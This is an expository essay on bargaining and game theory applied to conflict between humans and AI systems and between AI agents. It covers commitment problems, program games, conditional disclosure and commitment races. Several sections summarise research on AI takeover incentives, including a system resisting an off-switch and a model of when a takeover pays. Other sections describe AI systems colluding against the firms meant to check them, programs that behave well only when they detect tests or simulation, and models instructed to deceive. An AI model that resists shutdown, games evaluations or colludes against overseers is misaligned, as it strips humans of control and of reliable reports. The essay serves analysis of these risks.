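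Conceding in small steps fails if one step produces a large jump in strength. Powell calculates that if the parties are patient and a fight would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, a single concession makes war certain only if it shifts the chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. He considers jumps that large implausible for territory. They may be easier to imagine for computing capacity, if training a much stronger system requires some threshold amount.

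### Humanity and AI systems as the two sides

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this theory to conflict between people and artificial general intelligence. He considers AI systems that have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Humanity is the declining side. Goldstein expects AI systems to become more likely to win a conflict because more data and computing power make them predictably better, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly improve other AI systems. The last two of these could make the shift in power abrupt.

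The argument is weaker for AI than for the historical cases because people build the AI systems and could stop making them stronger, whereas Germany could not stop Russia's growth without a war. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a two-period model in which humans can halt the transition to more capable and independent AI after the first period. If they do not, they have to make a new agreement with a system whose capability, independence and bargaining power have all changed. Halting is harder in practice when several companies or states compete, because each may expect the others to carry on.

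Goldstein identifies two likely subjects of dispute that are themselves sources of power. An AI system with almost any goal could pursue it better by improving itself, and people would want to limit that. The system would also have a reason to resist an off-switch, since accepting one would make it weaker. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a small improvement would make the system stronger.

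The results on small steps suggest that he is too pessimistic. A little self-improvement is a small shift that the parties can bargain over, provided that it does not lead to a sudden jump. The off-switch is harder because it either works or it doesn't. It resembles the problem that Baliga and Sjöström describe in civil wars, where rebels usually have to give up their weapons as part of a settlement and then depend on the government's goodwill.

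### The difficulty of measuring an AI system's strength

The other part of Goldstein's argument concerns information. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, do not show how likely an AI system is to win a conflict. No such conflict has happened before, and one might take place largely over data and networks. AI systems are also hard to interpret and can behave unpredictably in new situations.

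All this explains why both sides would be uncertain, but not why they would disagree. Goldstein adds that AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people, and that many people may refuse to take an AI system seriously as an opponent and so assume they would certainly win. These are better reasons to expect the two sides' estimates to differ, though he offers them as predictions, without data.

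Uncertainty about growth can also cause a fight over a shift in power that could have been handled peacefully. In the two-period dispute, suppose A thinks its later chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. Its later payoff would be 40 in the first case and 0 in the second, so peace is worth at most 120 on average and A attacks for 130. If A had known that its chance would be 0.5, it could have expected up to 140 from peace. A slow-growing AI system would therefore want people to measure its progress accurately, while a fast-growing one would want to appear slow-growing.

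### AI systems too strong to need a deal

A far stronger AI system might not bargain at all. Goldstein accepts this and limits his argument to a wide middle range of power. Systems much weaker than humanity pose little risk, and he compares much stronger ones to people who step on ants. Suppose humans had a 1 per cent chance of winning a fight over 100 units, and fighting would leave the AI system half a unit worse off whether it won or lost. The AI system would then give up at most 1.5 units to avoid fighting. A bargaining range still exists, but people would not be happy with any agreement in it.

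How useful the theory is then depends on how long AI systems stay in the middle range, and Goldstein's other arguments imply that they might pass through it quickly. Expecting them to leave that range also changes how humans should bargain while they are in it. If humans expect to have no chance of winning in the second period, peace is worth at most the 100 units they could get in the first. They do better by attacking now if their present chance of winning is above 0.55. Below that, they should settle for whatever they can get while they still have bargaining power.

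### A claim that confrontation is inevitable

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) argues that no stable peace between humans and an AI system is possible if the system would lose nothing by attempting a takeover.

In the model, the system earns one unit of reward per step. While it cooperates, humans shut it down with a fixed probability at each step. The system can instead take over. A takeover always succeeds, but the system forfeits that step's reward and suffers a further one-off loss. Suppose the system values each step's reward at 0.99 of the previous step's and faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step. Cooperating is then worth 50.25 units, and taking over is worth 99 units minus the one-off loss. The system gains from a takeover if that loss is below 48.75 units.

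Saklakov then lets humans choose between trusting the system and shutting it down first. If the system gains by fighting, trusting it is a mistake, so humans shut it down. This reasoning requires a positive gain, but the theorem also covers a gain of exactly zero. In that case, the system is indifferent and has no reason to switch from cooperating to fighting, and humans have no reason to shut down a system that cooperates, so trust and cooperation are still a Nash equilibrium, though a fragile one.

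The fixed chance of shutdown is a more serious problem. If humans never shut the system down, cooperating is worth 100 units and taking over at most 99, so even a badly misaligned system prefers peace. In Saklakov's game, however, the system faces the same risk of shutdown even after humans decide to trust it. If trusting it meant leaving it running, peace would always be an equilibrium of the game. With a takeover cost of 10, peace would also be an equilibrium if the chance of shutdown were below about 1 in 800 per step.

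This makes the conflict another commitment problem, in which humans cannot credibly promise to leave the system on. They may have good reasons not to make that promise, since a misaligned system could do harm without taking over. The model does not include such harm.

The result also depends on assuming that a takeover is certain to succeed and that humans offer the system nothing extra for cooperating. If a failed attempt ends in shutdown and the takeover cost is 1, the system needs a better than 52 per cent chance of success for a takeover to be worth attempting. With a takeover cost of 10, raising the system's reward for cooperating by 77 per cent would remove its incentive to fight. Saklakov's model gives a patient system a reason to take over if it is sure of winning, expects an eventual shutdown and gets nothing extra for cooperating, but it does not make confrontation inevitable outside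 those conditions.

### Limiting how fast AI systems improve

Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving one another. In the two-period dispute, a cap works if it keeps humanity's later chance of winning at 0.4 or more. The longer example suggests that slower growth can help even if AI systems eventually become just as strong, because people receive more of the benefits in the meantime.

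A misaligned AI system might accept a cap on its capabilities to avoid being attacked, just as a rising state might limit its own strength. But people would have to comply too, including developers who profit from stronger systems. A cap also reassures people only if they can measure capabilities well enough to notice a breach, which Goldstein considers difficult. Better measurement should therefore come before a cap.

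### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing the law instead. They argue that current law leaves humans and AI systems in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side's best move is to permanently disempower or destroy the other. They would let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies can. Both sides could then gain from many small trades.

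Repeated trade gives each side a reason to honour the next small contract. It protects less well against the attack that Salib and Goldstein worry about most, because a destroyed side cannot retaliate by ending trade. Fearon's gunslingers, for example, could still have a reason to shoot each other after years of doing business together.

Trade raises the value of peace. In the two-period dispute, if trade created another 20 units in the first period and a fight would end that trade, B could offer A as much as A would get by fighting. Gains in the second period would not help if B made the final offer, because B could then keep them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* raises a similar worry. In its model, an AI system that does not care about people and has a strong bargaining position can leave them below the baseline for a mutually beneficial arrangement, even if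 it depends on them completely.

Rights also need someone to enforce them. Human courts could hold a company to its contract with an AI system, but a legislature could repeal the AI system's rights, as Baliga and Sjöström note of constitutional protections for minorities. Courts could enforce a contract against an AI system only while people were strong enough to make it obey. The proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* therefore makes human promises more credible in the near term, but does much less for the credibility of promises that AI systems would have to keep after becoming stronger.

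### Promises and payments

A developer could also offer an AI system a deal, such as payment for revealing that its goals differ from those the developer intended. Such deals would be cheaper with risk-averse systems of the kind Forethought proposes. Whether either side could trust the other depends mainly on who has to act first.

If humans hand over resources now in return for restraint later, they rely on the system to keep its promise when it may be stronger than they are. B faces this problem in the two-period dispute, and a larger payment now does not solve it. If the system does its part now and humans pay later, humans do not need to trust it beyond that exchange, as long as they can check what it delivered.

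An AI system has difficulty trusting a deal with its developer, because the developer controls much of what the system sees and could invent an offer as a test, or retrain the system before paying. An independent trustee who holds the payment would help, as would enforceable property rights, but the system would still need a way to confirm that these exist. A developer that expects to make many such deals has a reason to honour the early ones, but only if later systems can find out whether it did.

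The form of payment also affects how much power shifts to the system. Paying in computing capacity would strengthen the system and could recreate Ethelred's trap. Less power would shift if the money went to a trustee who could spend it only on a purpose the system values, and the system could not redirect it.

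## Using conditional commitments and disclosure between agents that can inspect each other

Nobody enforces the even split in the grabbing game, but agents that run on code may not need an enforcer. If each agent's program can read the other's before either acts, as in a program game, each agent can make its restraint conditional on the other's code.

### Cooperating with a copy

Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that program games allow cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. His program compares the other player's code with its own, then cooperates if the two are identical and defects if they are not.

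Suppose A and B both submit this program in the grabbing game. The codes match, so both keep the deal and each gets 50 units. If B submits any other program, the codes don't match and A's program grabs, so B gets at most 40. Neither agent gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium of the program game, even though keeping the deal is never a best reply in the grabbing game. Two programs that always grab are also an equilibrium of the program game.

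*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the idea back to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and calls this equilibrium brittle because both players must submit exactly the same program. If B's programmer renames a single variable, the programs no longer match and the agents fight. Agents developed separately by two firms would almost never have identical code.

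### Cooperating without a match

A more robust program checks what the other program will do instead of how it is written. The program in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) searches for a proof that its counterpart will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No counterpart can exploit it, because a sound proof system proves only true statements.

Two of these programs will cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both programs cooperate. If it had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The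 system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs cooperate. Both programs find this proof and cooperate.

Caspar Oesterheld's program uses simulation instead. With a small probability, say 1 per cent, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. Two such programs simulate each other about 100 levels deep on average, until one of them cooperates unconditionally and the levels above copy it. In the grabbing game, a program that always grabs can exploit the small chance of unconditional cooperation only slightly, getting 40.3 units instead of 40, still well short of 50. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that the simulating and proof-seeking programs also cooperate with each other, so two firms need not choose the same method.

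A program's default action matters, however. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its counterpart will defect. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that this program is always exploited by one that defects unless it finds a proof that its counterpart will cooperate. The two programs are identical except that cooperation and defection are swapped, so they must act in opposite ways when they meet. The program that defects by default cannot be exploited, so it must defect while the other cooperates.

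Some pairings remain unsolved. If a counterpart cooperates only because its search has failed, a proof-seeking program has to prove that the search failed, and that proof may be longer than the program's limit.

### What conditional commitments can achieve

The folk theorem by Kalai and co-authors, which is behind the checklist of causes, extends the idea from programs to any device that lets a player commit conditionally. It shows that any outcome is an equilibrium if it gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold it to. In the grabbing game, each agent can hold the other to 40 units by grabbing, so every split that gives both at least 40 is an equilibrium. This theorem applies in a single round, whereas the folk theorem for repeated games requires patient players.

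*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives a simple proof for two players, in which each player commits to its part of the chosen outcome if the other does its part, and otherwise to whatever hurts the other most. The paper also describes a difficulty with commitments that depend directly on the other side's action. If A commits to do whatever B does, and B commits to do the opposite of whatever A does, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. If each commits to do what the other does, the commitments are satisfied whether both keep the deal or both grab. The paper assumes that the players take the outcome that is better for both if there is one, and otherwise get the worst payoff in the game.

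Kalai and co-authors avoid the loop by making each player's commitment depend on the other player's commitment device rather than on that player's action. Each device has a fixed reply to every other device, so it can find its reply in one step. Like the copy program, though, these devices cooperate only with exact devices specified in advance.

### How proof can end secrecy

The folk theorem assumes that the agents have no private information. A strong B could not avoid a fight by claiming to be strong, but suppose it can now prove its type by letting A inspect it. B can withhold this evidence but cannot fake it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that, under some conditions, being able to prove one's type leads every type to reveal itself, which economists call unravelling.

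As in the earlier example, B may be weak, middling or strong, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and fighting payoffs of 20, 35 and 50. Suppose that once A knows B's type, they settle at the midpoint of the bargaining range, which gives B 30, 45 or 60 units, and that if A does not know, it makes a final offer.

If every type stays silent, A's best offer is 35, which a strong B refuses because it can get 50 by fighting. A strong B does better still by proving its strength, which gets it 60. A can therefore infer that a silent B is weak or middling. A still offers a silent B 35, so a middling B also proves its type and gets 45. Only a weak B then has a reason to stay silent, so A takes silence as a sign of weakness. As a result, A knows B's type in every case, and they never fight.

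Unravelling requires that, at each step, the strongest type still silent gains by disclosing. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies cases where that type gains nothing, because the side that receives the evidence then makes an offer that takes the whole gain from agreement. If A could still make a final offer after learning B's type, it would offer a strong B exactly 50, leaving B no better off than if it fought. Ali and colleagues find that in such settings, outcomes ranging from full disclosure to complete silence can be equilibria. Unravelling can also fail if producing evidence takes resources, or if A cannot tell whether a silent B has any evidence to show.

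### When inspection exposes a weakness

Inspectors may also learn more than B wants them to. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could avoid a war by letting its rival assess its army, but the inspectors would also discover the army's weak point.

In the compute dispute, suppose B's systems have a flaw in one of two places. If A attacks the right place, A gains 5 units and B loses 15. If A attacks the wrong place, A loses 10. Without knowing where the flaw is, A would lose 2.5 units on average by attacking, so it does not attack. But if A can inspect B, it learns both B's strength and the location of the flaw.

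A strong B that allowed inspection would settle for 60 units and then lose 15 to the attack, leaving it with 45, less than the 50 it expects from fighting. A weak B would also refuse inspection, because it would get 30 − 15 = 15 with one and can get 20 without. A therefore faces the same gamble as before, and when it makes the low offer, it fights every strong B, even though B could have proved its strength.

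A would promise not to attack the flaw, but once it knew where the flaw was, it would gain 5 units by breaking the promise.

### Disclosing only to a committed counterpart

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional as well. In their commitment games, each player learns its own type, and then all players simultaneously submit devices. Each device has one rule for whether to reveal the player's type to each counterpart and another for how to act. Both rules can depend on the counterparts' devices.

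A strong B can then submit a device that reveals B's strength only if A's device rules out attacking the flaw and accepts a split of 40 for A and 60 for B.

| What a strong B does | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent and fights | 30 | 50 |
| Opens itself to inspection unconditionally | 45 | 45 |
| Reveals its type only to a committed A | 40 | 60 |

A would like the unconditional inspection best, but B will never offer it. Both prefer the conditional arrangement to a fight.

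The general theorem extends the one by Kalai and co-authors to games with private information. Any outcome the players could reach if they all knew each other's types is an equilibrium outcome of the commitment game, as long as every type of every player expects at least what it would get if the others punished it. No other payoffs are possible in equilibrium. The equilibrium outcomes therefore include every efficient outcome that meets this condition.

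To prove this, DiGiovanni and Clifton give all players devices that recognise one another. If every device belongs to the expected set, all players reveal their types and carry out the agreed plan. If one player submits a device outside this set, the others share their types only with each other and play whatever limits the deviator's payoff most. Since the agreed plan gives every type at least that payoff, nobody gains by deviating.

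The punishers have to keep their types private because a player that knows its opponent's type can choose a better reply. If B revealed its type before checking A's device, A could refuse to commit and then attack the flaw. Devices that disclose unconditionally, as in earlier work by Peters and Szentes, can support fewer outcomes.

The theorem also drops incentive compatibility, the requirement that no type gain by posing as another. Because of that requirement, no voluntary procedure could guarantee peace when a strong B was unlikely. With these devices, a weak B cannot pose as strong, because A ignores claims without proof. It can only refuse to reveal its type, and A punishes that refusal. A can therefore give a strong B 60 units and a weak B 30, however likely each type is, and expect 10 units more than from fighting.

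The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem no longer applies, for the same reason. The seller who valued a block of server time at 30 and the buyer who valued it at 50 could prove those values to each other and trade at 40.

A might still prefer the old procedure. If B is strong with probability 0.3, A expects 61 units from the arrangement above, but it expected 65 when it could make a final offer of 20. A accepts 61 only because B's device will otherwise fight, which leaves A with 51. In another equilibrium, the devices give a strong B 50 units and a weak B 20, and A expects 71. The theorem does not determine which of these equilibria the agents will reach.

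The devices in the proof recognise only each other, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also adapted Oesterheld's simulating program. Their version checks whether the other programs reveal their types and cooperate, but with a small probability it reveals its own type and cooperates regardless of what the others do. If that probability is 1 per cent and no payoff exceeds 100 units, a player can gain at most about 2 units by deviating.

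### What these results take for granted

The theorem assumes that players can verify each other's types. A may learn how B bargains by reading B's code, but B's strength may also depend on hardware, money or allies that the code does not show. B must also prove that the code it shows A is the code that controls its behaviour. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that A may learn B's private information as soon as it reads the code. They suggest keeping that information separate from the code for B's strategy, so that A can inspect the strategy without seeing the information.

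Most AI systems today are neural networks, which other agents cannot read like ordinary code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* points out that a network's millions of parameters are largely uninterpretable to another network, and that many sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour. Even with readable code, no general method can verify how every program will behave.

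Agents may therefore have to rely on partial information. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) considers agents that cooperate with others similar enough to themselves. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much eight simple programs could learn about one another in a Prisoner's Dilemma. When programs required 80 per cent confidence before cooperating, there was no cooperation with 47 per cent of the information needed to identify the opponent revealed, but every simulated population cooperated fully at 48 per cent. When programs required certainty, they cooperated only under full transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs, but the results suggest that gradually making agents more transparent may not increase cooperation until transparency reaches a threshold, where cooperation rises sharply.

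Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can replace its program with one that looks the same but acts differently, inspection adds no new outcomes in equilibria without randomisation. Testing an agent from the outside may fail in this way. If B's program can distinguish tests from real disputes, it can behave well in every test and still grab in a real dispute.

A trusted random signal is easier to obtain for an ordinary lottery, since A and B could agree on a natural source of randomness that neither controls. The simulating program needs a more elaborate signal, one that coordinates when programs cooperate unconditionally across many levels of simulation without revealing which level a program is on. A program that could detect that it was being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

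Finally, the players must choose their devices simultaneously. If A could commit first and B could see the commitment, A might insist on the equilibrium that gives it 71 units, leaving B to accept or fight. Even with simultaneous choices, firms that develop their agents separately may produce devices that cannot verify each other or that aim at different splits.

The transparency that would let A and B avoid a fight could also help them deceive the firms that run them. Duclaux and colleagues study cooperation mainly as a model of collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work.

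### Language models that read and write programs

Language models can read and write code, so researchers can now run program games that used to exist only in theory. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the code had uninformative class names and 84 per cent when every name was scrambled. Models made more mistakes with strategies that act at random.

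The grabbing game gives a rough idea of how accurate A needs to be. Suppose A keeps the deal whenever it predicts that B's program will keep it. B then prefers an honest program only if A reads the program correctly more than six times out of seven, or about 86 per cent of the time. One of the two scores is above that threshold and the other is below it. Newer models are probably more accurate, but the task would also be harder in a real dispute, because B could write its code to mislead A.

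Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each copy could read its rival's previous program and rewrite its own, ten times in total. Copies told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents more often and were the only ones that regularly used feints, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. In simulations of which instructions would spread, both cooperative and deceptive copies could persist in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complex game about collecting coins, copies told only to maximise their score took over. The first versions of the programs examined their opponent's code the most. Later versions did so much less and relied on the history of play instead, so much of the later cooperation may come from ordinary reciprocity.

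*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* used a language model to repeatedly improve a program in response to its partner's code, and the method solved several coordination games and a foraging task. The players in those games mostly want the same thing, so the results provide little evidence of how the method would handle an opponent trying to exploit it.

Conditional commitments work well for language models when somebody else enforces them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games that give players an incentive to defect. Without help, the models achieved 7 per cent of the possible gain from cooperating. This rose to 70 per cent when the models proposed and voted on a mediator that would act for every player who delegated to it, choosing its actions according to who had delegated. Contracts that attached payments to actions raised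 it to 80 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for repeated play. Ability made a large difference. With a mediator, Google's Gemini 3 Flash achieved 87 per cent and the older GPT-4o only 24 per cent.

The experimenters enforced every mediator and contract, and the players knew each other's payoffs, so the models did not have to build a commitment device or decide whether to disclose private information. Negotiating the terms can also be difficult. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) let models draft contracts in forms ranging from ordinary language to code, and found that they bargained poorly when their positions were unequal.

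### Secure hardware and deliberate forgetting

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that A and B could each place a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code, work out what the devices require and report only that. If a copy tried to send out anything the other side had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents.

Hardware that does part of this already exists. Trusted execution environments are sealed areas of a chip that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read, and they can produce cryptographic evidence of which program is running inside. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, cite measurements in which running language models this way on Nvidia's Hopper chips reduced performance by less than 7 per cent. They propose using such hardware to let agents commit to forgetting. A buyer's agent could examine a secret, decide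 whether it was worth the price, and lose all memory of it if it didn't buy.

In the compute dispute, A's copy could inspect B inside the sealed area and report only that B is strong, and the hardware could then erase the location of the flaw. B could prove its strength without any promise from A, and unravelling would work again.

Schlegel and Sun analyse these uses in theory and do not test them on real disputes. They acknowledge that attackers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its timing and memory use. The hardware also cannot verify the information B loads into it. It can show that a trustworthy program assessed B's defences, but B might have given that program a false description of them.

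### Why capable agents might still lack these tools

AI systems may eventually become much better than people at making credible commitments and proving facts about themselves. Clifton, who wrote the list of causes used here as a checklist, gives three reasons they might still fight.

Intense competition in the early stages may keep agents from becoming transparent enough to reach an agreement. An opaque agent might know how to build a more transparent successor, but if that took months, a rival could use the time to get ahead. Each side might therefore put off building one.

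AI systems could also become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect an opponent's inner workings or design a successor that both sides trust. In the meantime, they might be little better than people at solving these problems.

Some facts may also be impractical to prove. A very complex system's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that its counterpart could learn it only by simulating the system in many situations. The counterpart would also have to check that it was simulating the real system.

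These arguments are about future systems, and no data yet supports them. The first two describe a temporary problem, which developers could shorten by working on transparency and commitment before their agents need them. Limits on computation, however, might never go away.

### How better commitment could make conflict worse

Clifton also warns that even if perfect commitment and disclosure would prevent these conflicts, a partial improvement might cause more of them. For example, agents that can make more credible threats may make them more often.

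Suppose B can threaten to sabotage A unless A pays it 15 units. If B carried out the threat, A would lose 30 units and B would lose 10. If B cannot commit, it has no reason to carry out the sabotage, so A would not pay and B makes no threat. Now suppose B can commit but cannot see how its targets will respond. If 60 per cent of them would pay and 40 per cent have committed never to, B expects to gain 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 10 = 5 units from each threat. It therefore threatens everyone, and the sabotage destroys an average of 0.4 × (30 + 10) = 16 units per target.

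If B could also read its targets' commitments, it would threaten only those that pay, and no sabotage would occur. The targets that pay would then have good reason to adopt a visible policy of never paying. In this example, giving B the ability to commit before the ability to read its targets' commitments is worse than giving it neither.

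## Preventing fights over incompatible demands

Agents that can inspect each other and make conditional commitments can make almost any split of the pool an equilibrium, but they still have to pick the same split. If they pick different ones, they may fight even though neither wanted to.

In Nash's demand game, the simplest example, both sides name a demand at the same time. If the demands fit within the prize, each side gets what it asked for, and otherwise both get their disagreement payoffs. In the compute dispute, A would win a fight with probability 0.7, so fighting is worth 60 units to A and 20 to B. Demands of 65 by A and 35 by B are an equilibrium, because either agent would start a fight by asking for more and would lose units by asking for less. The same is true of every other split that gives A between 60 and 80. Chicken, in which each agent asked for 55 or 45, has only two peaceful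 equilibria, and the agents reach neither if both ask for 55.

Suppose A is built to demand its share under the Nash solution and B its share under the egalitarian one. If B values its first few units above 20 most, as before, A demands 73.3 units and B demands 36. The total is 109.3, so they fight, even though neither has private information and each demanded only its fair share under its own rule.

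More flexible agents could make the same demands. A could avoid the fight by asking for 64, but asking for 73.3 is better if it thinks B is more than 30 per cent likely to settle for the Nash share. B would have to be about 65 per cent sure that A will give way for its own demand to be worth making. The game rules out neither belief, and A can hold the first while B holds the second.

In *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, DiGiovanni and Clifton list miscoordination as the cause of conflict that remains even when agents have devices for conditional commitment and disclosure. They distinguish bargaining problems such as Chicken from pure coordination failures, in which both sides want the same thing, such as when two people try to meet in New York without having agreed on a place.

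### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when two companies train agents separately and the agents meet only after deployment. In its simplest game, two players each choose B or S. They get 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 and 2 if both choose S, and nothing if they differ. Both would choose B under a rule that maximises their total payoff, and S under a rule that protects the worse-off player. Under a rule that maximises the product of their payoffs, they would choose between B and S by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. All three rules are impartial in that swapping the players' names would not change the choice.

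Some agents in the experiments learned two policies, one for cooperating according to a chosen rule and another for punishing a partner that stopped cooperating. Such an agent can mistake its partner's different idea of fairness for cheating. In a second game, two agents move around a grid collecting coins. Some coins require both agents and benefit one of them more, while one agent can collect others alone. The agents' total benefit is highest if they always collect the shared coins. Under a more equal rule, the agent that gains less may sometimes take a coin for itself, which its partner may treat as a defection and punish.

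Stastny and colleagues found that learning methods designed to produce cooperation failed in these games when the agents followed different norms. Cooperation rose significantly when agents could accept several norms and looked for one that both allowed. But other agents can exploit this flexibility. If A accepts either norm and B accepts only the one that favours B, they will always use B's norm, so each side has a reason to accept only its favourite.

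The experimenters chose the norms for these small learning agents, whereas language models learn norms from human text. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) reviews later work, including a finding that fairness in language-model bargaining emerges from pretraining without any explicit guarantee. In other studies it covers, prompts that pushed models to maximise reward were associated with more fairness violations, and fine-tuning for reward destroyed the symmetry between two negotiators. Careful ordering of training tasks restored nearly equal outcomes. Models from different companies may therefore start with similar fairness norms, but a principal who wants a tougher negotiator can easily change those norms.

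### Focal points

People often coordinate without talking by choosing whatever stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. In the even match, a 50–50 split stands out, so two agents might both ask for 50 because each expects the other to.

Uneven disputes often have several focal points. If A is stronger, it could argue for the 70–30 split that matches the chances of winning, while B could argue for equal shares. Stastny and colleagues attribute this problem to asymmetry. Every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium that treats the players alike, but an asymmetric game may not. Symmetry still doesn't prevent a fight if one side expects the other to give way. An agent may also gain by appearing not to notice the focal point, if its rival then adjusts.

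Language models trained on much the same text might find the same options salient. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) investigates this by comparing more than 20 models with people on coordination, cooperation and competition tasks. Shared focal points would be most useful to agents from different developers that must coordinate without communicating.

### The race to commit first

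An agent can also try to settle the matter by committing before its rival does. In the game of 55 and 45, if A visibly locks in a demand of 55, B's best reply is to demand 45. Both agents therefore want to commit first. If news of a commitment takes time to arrive, both may lock in 55 before either learns what the other has done. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo named this problem the "commitment race".

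Suppose an agent gets 45 if it waits. If it commits now, it gets 55 unless its rival has already committed, in which case they fight and it gets 40. Committing is better if the chance that the rival has already committed is below two thirds. If both agents estimate that chance at one half, both commit, and they fight.

An agent could avoid the fight with a conditional commitment to demand 55 unless its rival has already locked in 55, and to accept 45 if it has. But a rival that expects this commitment has a strong incentive to lock in 55, which leaves the flexible agent with the smaller share. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni warns that AI systems could reject conditional commitments for this reason and stick to unconditional demands.

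The *Boomerang* proposal would make every commitment provisional for a fixed time. In its example, two drivers in a game of Chicken both commit to driving straight on, one second apart, before the later driver has seen the earlier commitment. A crash gives each driver −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −20 and the other gets 10. Each must file a sealed final decision before the provisional period ends, and only the later driver may make it conditional on the other's. The later driver can therefore choose to swerve if the earlier one does not back out, which avoids a crash. An extra rule lets them improve on this outcome. For example, both could stop and the later driver could pay the earlier driver one unit, which would leave them with −1 and 11.

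Commenters objected that the driver who is ahead would rather make an irrevocable commitment outside the system. The proposal assumes that committing inside the system is easier or more credible than committing outside it, which its author considers the hardest part to achieve. An agent might also make its decision credible early by leaving it with a trusted proxy. The protocol would work best where one institution already controls which commitments count, such as a trading platform that executes only registered contracts.

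### DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026, covers both the race and the bargaining that follows. It divides the interaction at a time T, when each agent first knows which single program the other has committed to.

After T, the programs report their demands and what each agent will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the agents split the resource accordingly. If not, each agent carries out its fallback, which may be to fight or to leave the resource alone. For example, a program could demand everything if it can prove that the other would eventually accept, and otherwise demand at least half.

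Before T, an agent has three kinds of move. It can commit, open or close channels of information about the other agent's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities.

Commitments can be partial. An agent might rule out accepting less than 40 units but leave the rest of its strategy open, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor with known goals. Its developer might write a norm of impartiality into a model specification (a document describing how a model should behave) and let outsiders audit it. A partial commitment lets an agent secure something early, before it has worked out a more sophisticated commitment or is able to make one.

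An agent that is not ready to commit can protect itself by closing the channel through which it would learn of the other agent's commitments. Suppose A wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet prove that it will. B might lock in a high demand in the meantime, expecting A to adjust. If A shows that it will not look at B's commitments until its own commitment is ready, B's early demand cannot influence A. But B can use the same tactic, and then neither agent sees what the other has locked in.

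DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents play a Nash equilibrium, because that would require each to have accurate beliefs about the other's program. An agent could seek accurate beliefs by inspecting the other's commitment first, but a program can demand more from a rival that has inspected it, since inspecting suggests a willingness to adjust. Past behaviour may also be a poor guide if the stakes were lower then. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that, under certain conditions on their beliefs, players of a repeated game eventually learn to play approximately an equilibrium. Their result is more relevant to purchasing agents that trade every day than to two agents in a single large dispute.

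The model also allows for agents that do not maximise expected utility, whose abilities change, or that commit at different times. It assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that there is no private information. Only two agents interact at a time, so the model does not explicitly represent reputation, and it leaves out strategic choices by the developers. This qualitative framework helps analysts work out which moves might lead to a fight, but it does not estimate how often fights will happen.

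DiGiovanni expects that adding private information would not greatly change which remedies look most promising. The compute dispute gives some reason for caution about this judgement, because if A does not know B's strength, it cannot tell which fallbacks B would prefer to a fight.

### Making a clash less harmful

If agents cannot be sure of agreeing, their principals can try to make disagreement less destructive. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a representative, who chooses whether to demand the desert or give way, and whether to raise an army. A country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so both representatives will raise one. If both also demand the desert, the countries go to war.

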